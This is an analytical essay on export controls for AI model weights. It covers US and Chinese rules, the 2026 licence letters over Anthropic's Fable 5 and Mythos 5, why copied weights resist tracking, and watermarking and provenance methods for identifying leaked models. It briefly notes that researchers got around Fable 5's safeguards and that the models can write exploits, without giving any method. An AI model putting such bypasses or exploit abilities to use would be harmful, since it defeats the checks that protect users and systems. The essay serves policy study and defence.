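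Refusing a foreign buyer a model weaker than one they could download for free achieves little. But the number of operations measures the size of the training run, not the model's abilities, so a newer closed model might be far more capable than an older published one that took more computing. The number is also hard to check. An inspector with a copy of the weights could count the model's parameters, but would need the developer's records to establish how many operations the training took.

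Exporting controlled weights required a licence for every destination, and BIS would refuse by default unless the destination was on a short list of allies. An exemption let companies based in the listed countries receive weights without a licence. If they kept the weights outside those countries, such as in Malaysia, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required the storage site to comply with parts of BIS's security guidelines for approved data centres. The exemption required recipients of chips, but not recipients of weights, to certify how they would use them, so BIS would have had no routine record of where the exempt copies of weights went.

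BIS also claimed control over some weights that had never been in the United States. It treated a data centre full of American-controlled chips as a kind of factory and a model trained there as its product. If a Singaporean company had trained a large enough closed model on H100s in Johor, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Jakarta.

BIS would have struggled to learn of such a transfer. It told cloud companies that helping a customer from outside the listed countries to train a controlled model was a warning sign. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the company was supposed to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one, but a customer that planned to evade the rule could lie about its plans.

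BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody found out how well any of this worked. According to a July 2026 article in National Law Review, GAO concluded that BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. BIS removed 4E091 in its November 2026 rule on rented chips, and National Law Review's summary of that rule mentions no replacement control on weights. The only remaining control is the limit on passing on models trained on licensed H200s in China.

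### Encrypted weights

Sending weights abroad doesn't always count as an export, even when US rules control them. Section 734.18 of the EAR makes an exception for unclassified technology and software protected by end-to-end encryption. The file must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and nobody else may have the means to decrypt it. The encryption must meet a US government standard or be equally effective, and the sender must not deliberately store the file in a country under a US arms embargo.

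Suppose an American developer encrypts its weights in Virginia, stores a backup of several terabytes in Johor and keeps the key in the United States. Under section 734.18, the developer has not exported anything. But if it gives someone in Johor the key, typically 32 bytes long, knowing that they will then be able to read the weights, section 734.19 requires the same permission as for handing over the weights.

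The exception for encrypted data lets companies use ordinary cloud storage and internet routes without applying for a licence each time data passes through another country. It also means that a developer can keep several encrypted copies of a model abroad without having to tell BIS. The exception doesn't cover a model running in Johor, because the developer has to decrypt the weights there to run it.

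### The letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. The EAR allow such "is informed" letters, in which the government privately tells one company that it needs a licence.

Anthropic says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, describes the concern as unrestricted access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a single-source report that a China-linked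 group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this.

The regulations define a "foreign person" as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so the order also covered such people inside the country, including those employed by Anthropic. The 2025 rule, by contrast, had exempted permanent employees of companies based in the listed countries.

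Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign. An internet address suggests where someone is, but a French engineer visiting Boston may share one with an American colleague. The company said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and Kahn (2026) reports that it switched off both models for everyone that night. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that if the United States could do this from one day to the next, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models.

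On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later, a third letter ended the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security problems. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

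Mythos 5 did not return to the general public. According to National Law Review, only approved American institutions could use it in July, even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer it more widely. OpenAI had reportedly also accepted the government's right to approve some of its customers. Officials can evidently influence who uses a model without issuing a licence, and outsiders can check even less about an informal arrangement than about a licence.

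The government also made its decision with little outside scrutiny. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and did not need to. In a letter described by Duncan (2026), House members of both parties asked why the government had acted and whether other AI companies should expect the same.

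### Whether a reply can be an export

Commerce relied on two legal provisions, neither of which establishes that answering a question with a model is an export. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for restricting a user in Canada.

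Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reviews the legal definitions. A "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. BIS has usually taken "release" to mean that the foreigner receives or sees the technology itself. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets a reply, but doesn't see the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also treated the use of software over a network as outside export control if the provider handed over no technology or source code.

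Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can use the replies for distillation, training its own model on them to copy some of the original's abilities. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. With enough effort, an engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. The case for treating model access as an export looks even weaker, because someone with the object code has the whole working program, while a Fable user has only the replies.

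The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that a reply might itself be controlled technology. If a model told a user how to build a controlled item, the user would clearly have received the information. This avoids the argument about release, but it would cover only particular replies, not the whole model. The letter also didn't say which controlled items the models could help someone build.

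The government's security concern is stronger than its legal case. A foreign intelligence service can use a model's output to get code for a cyberattack wherever the weights are stored, so a control on weights alone would not address that danger. Hoefer also points out that a government can't take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late. These are good reasons for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

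BIS could also make such orders more predictable. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency publish technical thresholds in an existing temporary category for newly controlled items, so that developers would know in advance which models the agency considers dangerous.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the model is informational material, which American sanctions law protects from some controls. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so the court may have little left to decide.

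The November rule on rented chips does not settle when a model has been exported either, because it applies only if a chip has been exported. When a model runs in Virginia, there may be no exported chip, so Commerce had to treat access to the model as the export.

### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and its Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which would add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the additions as a proposal on 20 November. A separate duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately.

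Under the proposal, a developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain public evaluations at the time of export

The first threshold matches the American one, but no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by late October. ChinaTalk (2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training the largest took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models had at least 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. An inspector could count the parameters in a model's file, although a developer could avoid the 2 trillion threshold by stopping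 at 1.9 trillion.

The ranking test is much vaguer. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, its safety, the efficiency of its training or how often people use it, and the ministries do not name a ranking body. Because rankings change, the same weights might need a licence one month and not the next. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives the example of DeepInfer, software for making models run faster that DeepSeek released four days after the announcement. DeepInfer is not a model, but it supports one that ranked first for usage on the platform OpenRouter, so it might count as that model's core technology.

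For models above these thresholds, MOFCOM mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. In a statement reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it says that foreign customers may use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without an export licence. The same applies to "lightweight" versions on a user's own device, though MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight". This exemption covers restricted models and may not apply to a model trained on what China classes as "core data", which it proposes to prohibit from export altogether.

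A developer that copies restricted weights to its own servers abroad would need a licence even if it keeps full control of them, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains. MOFCOM proposes to grant the licence automatically where it considers the risk controllable. A Chinese developer that trained a model in Thailand and never brought the weights home, however, might argue that nothing had left China. The abandoned American rule was broader in this respect because it covered large closed models trained on American-controlled chips anywhere.

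Technology that is already public falls outside the proposed controls. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) points out that this exemption doesn't cover a model's first release, because the weights are not public until the developer releases them. The developer would need a licence, which MOFCOM again proposes to grant automatically and almost immediately. Colville notes that no procedure for automatic technology licences exists yet, and that China's automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. Colville expects MOFCOM to use the system mainly for monitoring, but MOFCOM could also use it to delay or block a release.

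Until the catalogue changes, developers only have to register. They must do so when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party become its owner or controller. Selling a company can therefore count as an export even if no files move. ChinaTalk connects this with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review, and under the new catalogue they could require an export licence for a similar sale.

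On the registration form, the exporter names the recipient, the user and the intended use. For a private sale, this gives MOFCOM a first entry in a chain of custody, provided the exporter recognises that it has to register. An open release has no particular recipient to name. Registration does not require approval, and early experience suggests it can be quick. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) quotes a state-media account's report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. State media had an interest in showing that the system was easy to use, and both companies are prominent enough to get quick attention.

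### One model, four arrangements

Suppose two equivalent closed models, one developed in the United States and the other in China, and each developer wants to serve a Malaysian-owned bank in Kuala Lumpur. Each model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, more than any published model, and has 2.5 trillion parameters. Neither used sensitive Chinese data.

| Arrangement | US weights rule, if enforced | US letter of 12 June, if it named the model | China's draft |
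|---|---|---|---|
| The bank uses the model online, and the weights stay in the developer's country | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| The developer runs the model on its own servers in Johor | No licence if the site meets the security conditions | Licence | Licence, possibly automatic |
| The developer gives the bank the weights | Licence, with a presumption of refusal | Licence | Licence |
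| The developer publishes the weights | No licence | Unclear | Licence, proposed to be automatic |

It is unclear whether the letter required a licence to publish the models' weights. The EAR exclude published software and technology, but Commerce had required a licence for any export of the two named models, and it could have argued that posting the weights online was itself an export. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion in its defence because its models were already widely available. That argument looks weak, since the public could use Fable but could not download it.

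In December 2026 the American developer can generally choose any of the four without a licence, as long as neither the recipient nor the use is restricted for another reason. BIS could change this for a particular model by sending another letter. The Chinese developer doesn't yet need a licence under the draft, but it must register before giving the bank the weights. The examples of DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest that it should also register an open release. The requirement is less certain if the developer runs the model on its own servers in Johor, because it neither sells nor licenses anything to a foreigner.

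The American weights rule would have required a licence to transfer a model's weights to one Malaysian bank, but not to publish them to the whole world, including China. There are reasons for the difference. The exclusion for published material protects free access to information, and nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But a developer that failed to get a licence for the bank could have published the model instead, and its only reason not to would have been its commercial interest in keeping the weights closed. China's draft would require a licence for the first release too, so MOFCOM could refuse it before the weights were published.

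## Why a copied file cannot be followed like a chip

If the American developer sends its weights to the bank in Kuala Lumpur under an export licence, the delivery fits export law well. Hoefer describes the export rules as built around separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, and here a file goes to a named bank on a known date. The difficulty comes after delivery, when the bank has a file it can read and the government wants to know whether anyone else has it too.

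The file does much worse than the Johor chips on the five conditions for a chain of custody:

| Condition | Chips in Johor | Weights at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The item can be identified | Each chip has its own number and key | The content can be identified, but exact copies are all alike |
| It is in one place at a time | Yes | No |
| Someone accountable records every handover | In part, across several companies | Only the transfers that the holder logs or declares |
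| The importing state checks the licence | Malaysia could check the crates but doesn't | There is no crate, so Malaysia could only ask for a declaration |
| Somebody notices a break | Yes, if someone counts the chips | Often only when a copy turns up elsewhere |

### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 32 bytes however large the file is. If someone changes a single digit in one of 2 trillion parameters, the hash is completely different. An inspector at the bank could therefore compute the hash to confirm that the bank holds exactly the model named on the licence.

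A copy of a model's weights found in Shenzhen would have the same hash as the original file. An investigator could use the hash to identify the model, but not to determine whether the copy came from a bank using the model, another customer or the developer.

A developer can add its name with a digital signature on the hash, which anyone can check with the developer's public key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its software for signing models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). That June it settled on a standard format (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). A model usually consists of several files, so the format lists each file with its hash and puts a single signature over the whole list.

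A signature would show whether a bank had given the inspector a weaker model in place of the licensed one, but it wouldn't help against theft. Anyone can copy the signature, which is a separate file, along with the weights, and the stolen model then passes the check because it is authentic and unaltered. Attestation wouldn't help either, because a weights file can't respond to a challenge, and anyone who copied it would also copy any secret key stored in it.

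A ledger can record events in the model's history. Developers can sign models with tools from a project called Sigstore. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* says the project has a public log, Rekor, that records signing events. A government could extend the idea to licensed transfers by having the developer and the bank both sign an entry for the delivery. Neither could then easily deny the delivery or change its recorded date.

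A bank employee who copied the weights to a portable drive would not record it, however, so the ledger would look the same as if no copy existed. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) proposes making records about models tamper-proof, but that protects only the entries somebody has made. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, proposes a longer chain of signed records, from the training data to each of the model's replies. That would help a customer check where a reply came from, but someone running a stolen copy would leave the records out.

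### The argument from copying

The case against tracing weights rests on three premises:

1. Copying a file leaves the original in place and unchanged.
2. Making a copy costs almost nothing.
3. The copy need not pass a border post or leave a record outside the holder's own systems.

If all three are true, a government can examine the licensed file, the customs records and every other outside record without learning whether a second copy exists.

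The first premise is the most secure. Goyal and Raizes (2025) point out in *Proofs of No Intrusion* that a perfect copy of ordinary data leaves no evidence. They note that all 50 US states require people to be notified promptly when their personal data is breached, but that these laws are hard to enforce because nobody can reliably detect the theft. A stolen chip leaves an empty slot in a rack, and random recalls work because the operator can't send in a chip it no longer has. The bank, however, could produce its weights every time BIS ordered it to, even after selling a hundred copies.

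The second premise needs some qualification because large files take time to move. A model with 2 trillion parameters, the size at which China's draft threshold begins, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at one byte per parameter.

| Speed of connection | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days |
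| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |

The last row suggests that the bank could protect the weights by limiting all traffic leaving the model's servers to 10 megabits a second. A thief would then need more than two weeks to send the weights out, which would give the bank time to notice. The limit would hardly affect ordinary use, since the connection could still carry about 200,000 words of replies a second. But it wouldn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, and a bank that wanted to pass them on could lift the limit.

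Using the copy costs much more than making it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding 2 terabytes takes 25 of them, which would require four of the eight-chip servers in Johor. Chip controls therefore give weights some indirect protection, mainly against thieves who have no data centre.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A network company may record that several terabytes left the bank for an unfamiliar address. If the data are encrypted, the company can't tell whether they were weights or a routine backup. The bank's own logs can show more, including who opened the file, from which machine and when.

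Even good logs can be hard to interpret, because running a model involves copying it. Each time a bank starts a model, its servers read the entire file into memory, so a bank that runs ten instances normally makes ten copies. If the log shows an eleventh full read, an auditor still has to find out whether that machine used the weights to answer questions or wrote them to a drive.

The premise is therefore weak when an outsider steals from a careful bank, which has every reason to keep good logs and read them, but strong when the bank itself diverts the weights, because it runs the logging system and can copy the file on a machine the system doesn't cover. An export licence has to deal with dishonest recipients as well as careless ones.

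A licensed model won't necessarily leak. The bank may well hold the only copy in Malaysia for years, but the government can't confirm that. If there is a gap in the paperwork for the Johor chips, someone can go and count them.

### Proving that a file is gone

A government might require the bank to delete the weights when the licence expires. An inspector could search the bank's servers and find nothing, but a copy could still be on a drive in somebody's desk. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that a company storing ordinary data cannot prove it kept no secret backup, because copying is undetectable. Deleting the decryption key would make every encrypted copy unreadable, but only if nobody had kept a copy of the key, which is far smaller than the weights and even easier to hide.

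*Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) mentions a limited exception. An inspector who knows exactly how much memory a device has can fill all of it with random data and then ask for the data back. The device can return everything only if it has overwritten whatever was there before. This might suit a small sensor, but filling one petabyte of data-centre storage over a 10-gigabit line would take more than nine days, and the method would still miss a copy on an unplugged drive.

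Quantum physics makes it possible to prove deletion, because an unknown quantum state can't in general be copied. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, showed how to encrypt a message so that the recipient can destroy it and produce a code proving this to the sender, after which even the decryption key won't recover the message. Earlier schemes that met the usual security standard without extra assumptions needed many qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, for each bit of the message. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*, reduced this to little more than one qubit per bit for long messages.

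At that rate, 2 terabytes would still take at least 16 trillion qubits, far more than any existing machine has. Even with enough qubits, the proof concerns an encrypted message that the recipient hasn't read, but the bank has to decrypt the weights to run the model on ordinary chips. It could save the decrypted file and then give a valid proof that it had destroyed the encrypted one.

A licence can still require a bank to delete its copies of the model weights. This makes keeping a copy an offence and gives an honest bank a reason to remove the weights from its backups. The government's evidence of deletion would be the bank's signed statement, and perhaps an auditor's report on the systems the auditor saw.

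### PGP and the printed book

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, including PGP, Phil Zimmermann's program for protecting email and files. A rule of 30 December 1996, quoted by Karn (1997), left printed encryption source code outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but still controlled the same code on a diskette or CD-ROM.

PGP's company took advantage of the difference. Hoffman, who worked there at the time, recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020) that he and the company's lawyers decided to print the complete source code in OCR-B, a typeface that scanners read easily. The book came out in mid-June 1997. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that activists bought its 12 volumes, totalling 6,000 pages, and took them to Norway to scan. By 13 August the code was on a University of Oslo website, according to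 IEEE Cipher. A Dutch site had posted it earlier, without any claim that the export was legal.

The export control delayed the lawful version by up to two months but did not keep the unlawful one off the internet, so it mostly inconvenienced people who wanted to obey it. The United States had no practical way to take the code back once it was on servers in Oslo and the Netherlands.

People have exported software by printing it in a book, but nobody could do that with a large model. At 2,000 bytes a page, 2 terabytes would fill a billion pages. Anyone willing to break the law, however, can send the file over today's networks instead.

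### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation, began posting designs for gun parts online in 2012. In May 2013 it added the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. Smithsonian magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet* reports 100,000 downloads in the first two days. On 8 May the State Department asked the organisation to remove the files, saying that posting them where foreigners could download them was an unlicensed export. Defense Distributed complied, but The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, offered to host the files and said it would not give in to pressure to remove them.

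Defense Distributed sued, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let it resume posting its files while the case continued (*Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*). The majority was mainly concerned about copying. If the organisation posted the files and then lost, they would stay online "essentially forever", so temporary permission would in effect be permanent. The dissenting judge objected that many of the files were already widely available. The majority answered that Defense Distributed also had new files that nobody outside the organisation had seen, including instructions for milling part of an AR-15 rifle.

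This is the clearest case of a control slowing the spread of files. The State Department could not recall the Liberator, but Defense Distributed posted none of its new designs for more than three years. The same reasoning would apply if a developer asked a court for temporary permission to publish controlled weights.

The State Department settled with Defense Distributed in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, which set off a new round of lawsuits. That summer New Jersey threatened legal action, and Defense Distributed took its files offline again and began mailing them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. It resumed distributing them online in 2020. According to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), it now screens visitors and refuses people outside the United States and unlicensed people in New Jersey. The screening controls who gets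 files from Defense Distributed, but not what recipients do with them.

BIS took over federal control of files for making guns on 26 May 2021. Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) states that anyone who wants to post a file that can readily be turned into code for making a gun needs a licence first. This is an exception to the general rule in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, under which published software falls outside the EAR. BIS could write a similar exception for published model weights, which its abandoned weights rule did not cover.

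Such an exception might face a First Amendment challenge on free speech grounds. In February 2026 the Third Circuit held that purely functional code with no expressive use is not protected, and that Defense Distributed had not given enough detail to show that its files were anything more. A government could argue that weights are also purely functional. A developer might reply that it publishes them partly so that researchers can study them. The ruling concerned a New Jersey law and does not settle the question for export controls. Defense Distributed has appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, where the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) lists the state's brief in opposition on 25 November and no decision yet on whether to hear the case.

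### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a licence for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others.

The four models had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters each, for a total of 118 billion. At two bytes per parameter, they take up 236 gigabytes, which someone could download over a 100-megabit home connection in a little over five hours. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two popular sites for sharing code and models, and Meta sent takedown requests.

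Vice reported that GitHub received a notice describing one user's copy of LLaMA as an unauthorised distribution, and that the copy was offline by the time of the report. Hugging Face's chief executive warned users not to upload the weights. These measures probably made LLaMA harder for casual users to find and riskier for companies to use, since they had no right to use it commercially. The measures could not remove it from the computers of people who had already downloaded it, and BitTorrent has no central copy for a host to delete.

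Meta's application process had controlled access to the weights for about a week. It resembled an export licence in that Meta vetted each recipient and set conditions on use, and it depended on every recipient keeping the file private. If all the approved researchers received identical files, Meta could not have told from the leaked weights alone who had broken the agreement.

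## Identifying a leaked or altered copy of a model

In January 2024 a language model called Miqu appeared on 4chan, where LLaMA had leaked a year earlier. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in most early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model that the French company Mistral had published. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that Miqu was his company's. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him as blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer, who had leaked a watermarked and quantised copy of an old model. (To quantise a model is to store its weights less precisely, which makes the file smaller.)

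Mensch mentioned the watermark but didn't say whether it had led Mistral to the customer. The company had only a few early customers, so it may have found the source by asking around.

A developer that finds a suspect model, or a government that licensed its export, may want to know three things: whether the model is the developer's, which licensee's copy leaked, and whether somebody has built a new model from the old one. Miqu raised all of them, because Mistral had itself built it from Meta's Llama 2. A hash is enough to recognise an exact copy, but quantising changes nearly every number in the file. The developer then has to look for a watermark, which is a mark it put into the model on purpose, or a fingerprint, which is a trait the model has anyway. (Researchers use the terms loosely, and some call inserted marks fingerprints.)

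A watermark that is the same in every copy of a model can show whose model it is. To find out who leaked a copy, the developer has to mark each licensee's copy differently.

### A different mark for each licensee

Suppose the American developer licenses its model to 100 banks and marks each copy with seven symbols, each 0 or 1. There are 128 possible marks, enough to give every bank a different one. If the copy in Kuala Lumpur carries 0110101 and a model with that mark turns up in Shenzhen, the developer can start by questioning the bank in Kuala Lumpur.

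The scheme fails if two banks compare their copies. The files are identical except for their marks, so the differences show where some of the marks' symbols are. If the first bank's mark is 0110101 and the second's is 0101101, the copies differ in the third and fourth positions. The banks can take the third symbol from the second mark and the fourth from the first, then release a copy marked 0100101. Because 100 of the 128 possible marks are in use, that mark probably belongs to an innocent bank.

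Collusion-resistant codes are designed for this problem. They usually assume that colluders can't change a mark where all their copies agree, because they can't find it. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, describe the best-known code, which Gábor Tardos published in 2003. It works as follows:

1. For each position, the developer picks a secret probability p, usually close to 0 or 1.
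2. Each licensee's copy gets a 1 in that position with probability p, and otherwise a 0.
3. When a leaked copy turns up, the developer looks at the positions where it has a 1. A licensee who also has a 1 there gains √((1−p)/p) points, and a licensee who has a 0 loses √(p/(1−p)).
4. The developer accuses anyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

If p is 0.1, a matching 1 adds three points and a 0 subtracts a third of a point. An innocent licensee has a 10% chance of gaining three points and a 90% chance of losing a third of a point, so its average score is zero. The colluders' symbols went into the leaked copy, so their combined score rises as the developer checks more positions.

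To catch at least one of up to c colluders, Tardos's code needs about this many positions:

100 × c² × ln(1/ε)

Here ε is the risk of accusing one particular innocent licensee. For five colluders and a risk of one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8, which Tardos rounds up to 14, so the code needs 100 × 25 × 14 = 35,000 positions. With 100 licensees, the risk of accusing any innocent one is at most about one in 10,000.

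Laarhoven and de Weger later proved, in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011), that 23.79 can replace the 100, which shortens the code in the example to about 8,200 positions. For very large groups of colluders, the constant falls to about 4.93. But the c² can't be removed, so doubling the number of colluders still roughly quadruples the length. Researchers developed these codes largely for films and music, where space is tight. Škorić and colleagues cite a rate of about seven readable symbols per minute of video, at which 8,200 positions would take almost 20 hours.

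### Whether weights can carry the code

A model with 2 trillion parameters has room for even the 35,000-position code, which would need only one mark for every 57 million parameters. Keeping the marks readable after someone alters the model is harder. A licensee can fine-tune the model and change every number in the file, including those where all the colluders' copies agree, so the assumption behind Tardos's guarantee may not hold. *BlackCATT* (2026) describes the standard ways of embedding tracing marks in models as inherently vulnerable to collusion. *ZK-Trace* (2026) points out that an earlier scheme with an anti-collusion code assumed the developer could read every mark exactly and gave no limit on false accusations for groups of any size.

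Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, tested how many marks a model can hold. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, to give a particular unusual reply to each of many secret prompts. They could add 24,576 of these prompt-reply pairs without a significant loss of performance. If a pair's presence counts as a 1 and its absence as a 0, each copy in Tardos's scheme would hold about half of the 35,000 pairs, or 17,500, so in theory even the original code would fit.

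Fine-tuning removes some of the inserted pairs, however. When Nasery and colleagues inserted 8,192 pairs and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, just over 60% of the pairs survived. The share was smaller when they inserted more pairs. Each lost pair turns a 1 into a 0 without the colluders having to find that pair.

In a separate test with 2,048 marked copies, Nasery and colleagues almost always identified a member of a group of three colluders if each copy held about 500 pairs. The number of pairs that guarantees success rises steeply with group size, and is nearly 800 times as high for five colluders as for three. The researchers argue that large groups are unlikely because the colluders would have to run all their copies to answer each question. Having to do so would discourage a company trying to save money, but perhaps not a government. The researchers left the combination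 of collusion and fine-tuning to later work.

A newer scheme, which gives each licensee's copy its own code, comes closer to what an export licence would need. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes the scheme for models that consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Secret prompts steer a marked copy towards particular experts, and the choice of experts reveals the licensee's code. The code has 16 positions with four possible symbols each, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The developer trains 64 small sets of weight changes once, then adds a different selection of 16 to each licensee's copy.

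Liu and colleagues tested five models from Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Allen Institute for AI. With access to the weights, they identified the right licensee every time, even among 10,000. From the text of a model's replies alone, they recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 trials. They had no false positives on the unmarked versions of the models, but five models are far too few to establish a false-positive rate of one in a million.

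The marks mostly survived alteration:

| Change to the marked copy | Share of code positions still readable |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | At least 98% |
| Compression of the marked weights to 4 bits, reading only replies | At least 84% |
| Removal of a quarter of the experts, reading the choice of experts | 69–77% |
| Removal of up to half of the experts, reading the weights directly | 100% |

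With the marks added, the models kept an average of 96.9% of their accuracy, but Moonshot's model fell from 55.8% to 49.9% on a programming test.

Liu and colleagues could always identify at least one colluder in groups of up to 30 when there were 100 licensees, and in groups of up to five when there were 10,000. This is impressive for a 16-position code, but they tested only one way of combining the copies, whereas Tardos's guarantee covers every way that doesn't change the marks the copies share.

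An exporter of model weights might have a few dozen foreign licensees, which is well within these limits. BIS could require the developer to mark every exported copy with something like a serial number and to deposit the list of marks with the agency.

A match would still be limited evidence against a licensee, because it identifies the copy that leaked but not the person who leaked it. A hacker may have stolen the weights from the Kuala Lumpur bank. The developer can also produce a copy with any licensee's mark, so a copy leaked from its own offices could carry the bank's mark. An independent body that marked the copies and kept the secrets would reduce that problem, but the weights could also leak from that body.

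### Testing whether one model descends from another

If the developer never marked its model, or a new owner has changed it heavily, investigators can look for similarities inherited from the original. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that matches the units in each layer of one model to the most similar units in another. Each layer contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary because training normally starts from random numbers. Unit 57 in one model therefore has no particular tendency to match unit 57 in a model that started separately, but the matching units appear in the same order if one model came from the other.

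The test produces a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would align at least this closely. Investigators can therefore choose the false-positive rate in advance. Zhu and colleagues also applied the test to Miqu and confirmed that it came from Llama 2.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) turns several such comparisons into a tool that anyone can run on a laptop. The tool downloads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a 15-gigabyte model and compares it with a database of 37 well-known models.

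Investigators often can't get the suspect model's weights and can only send it questions. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on models' tendency to remember later training examples better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so how well an unrelated model remembers an example shouldn't depend on its place in that order. If the suspect model remembers the later examples slightly better, it probably descends from the developer's model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares the suspect model's replies with the original's, using unrelated models as a baseline.

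| Study | What the test needs | Models tested | Related models found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | 21 models, 210 pairs | All 69 related pairs | Rate set in advance |
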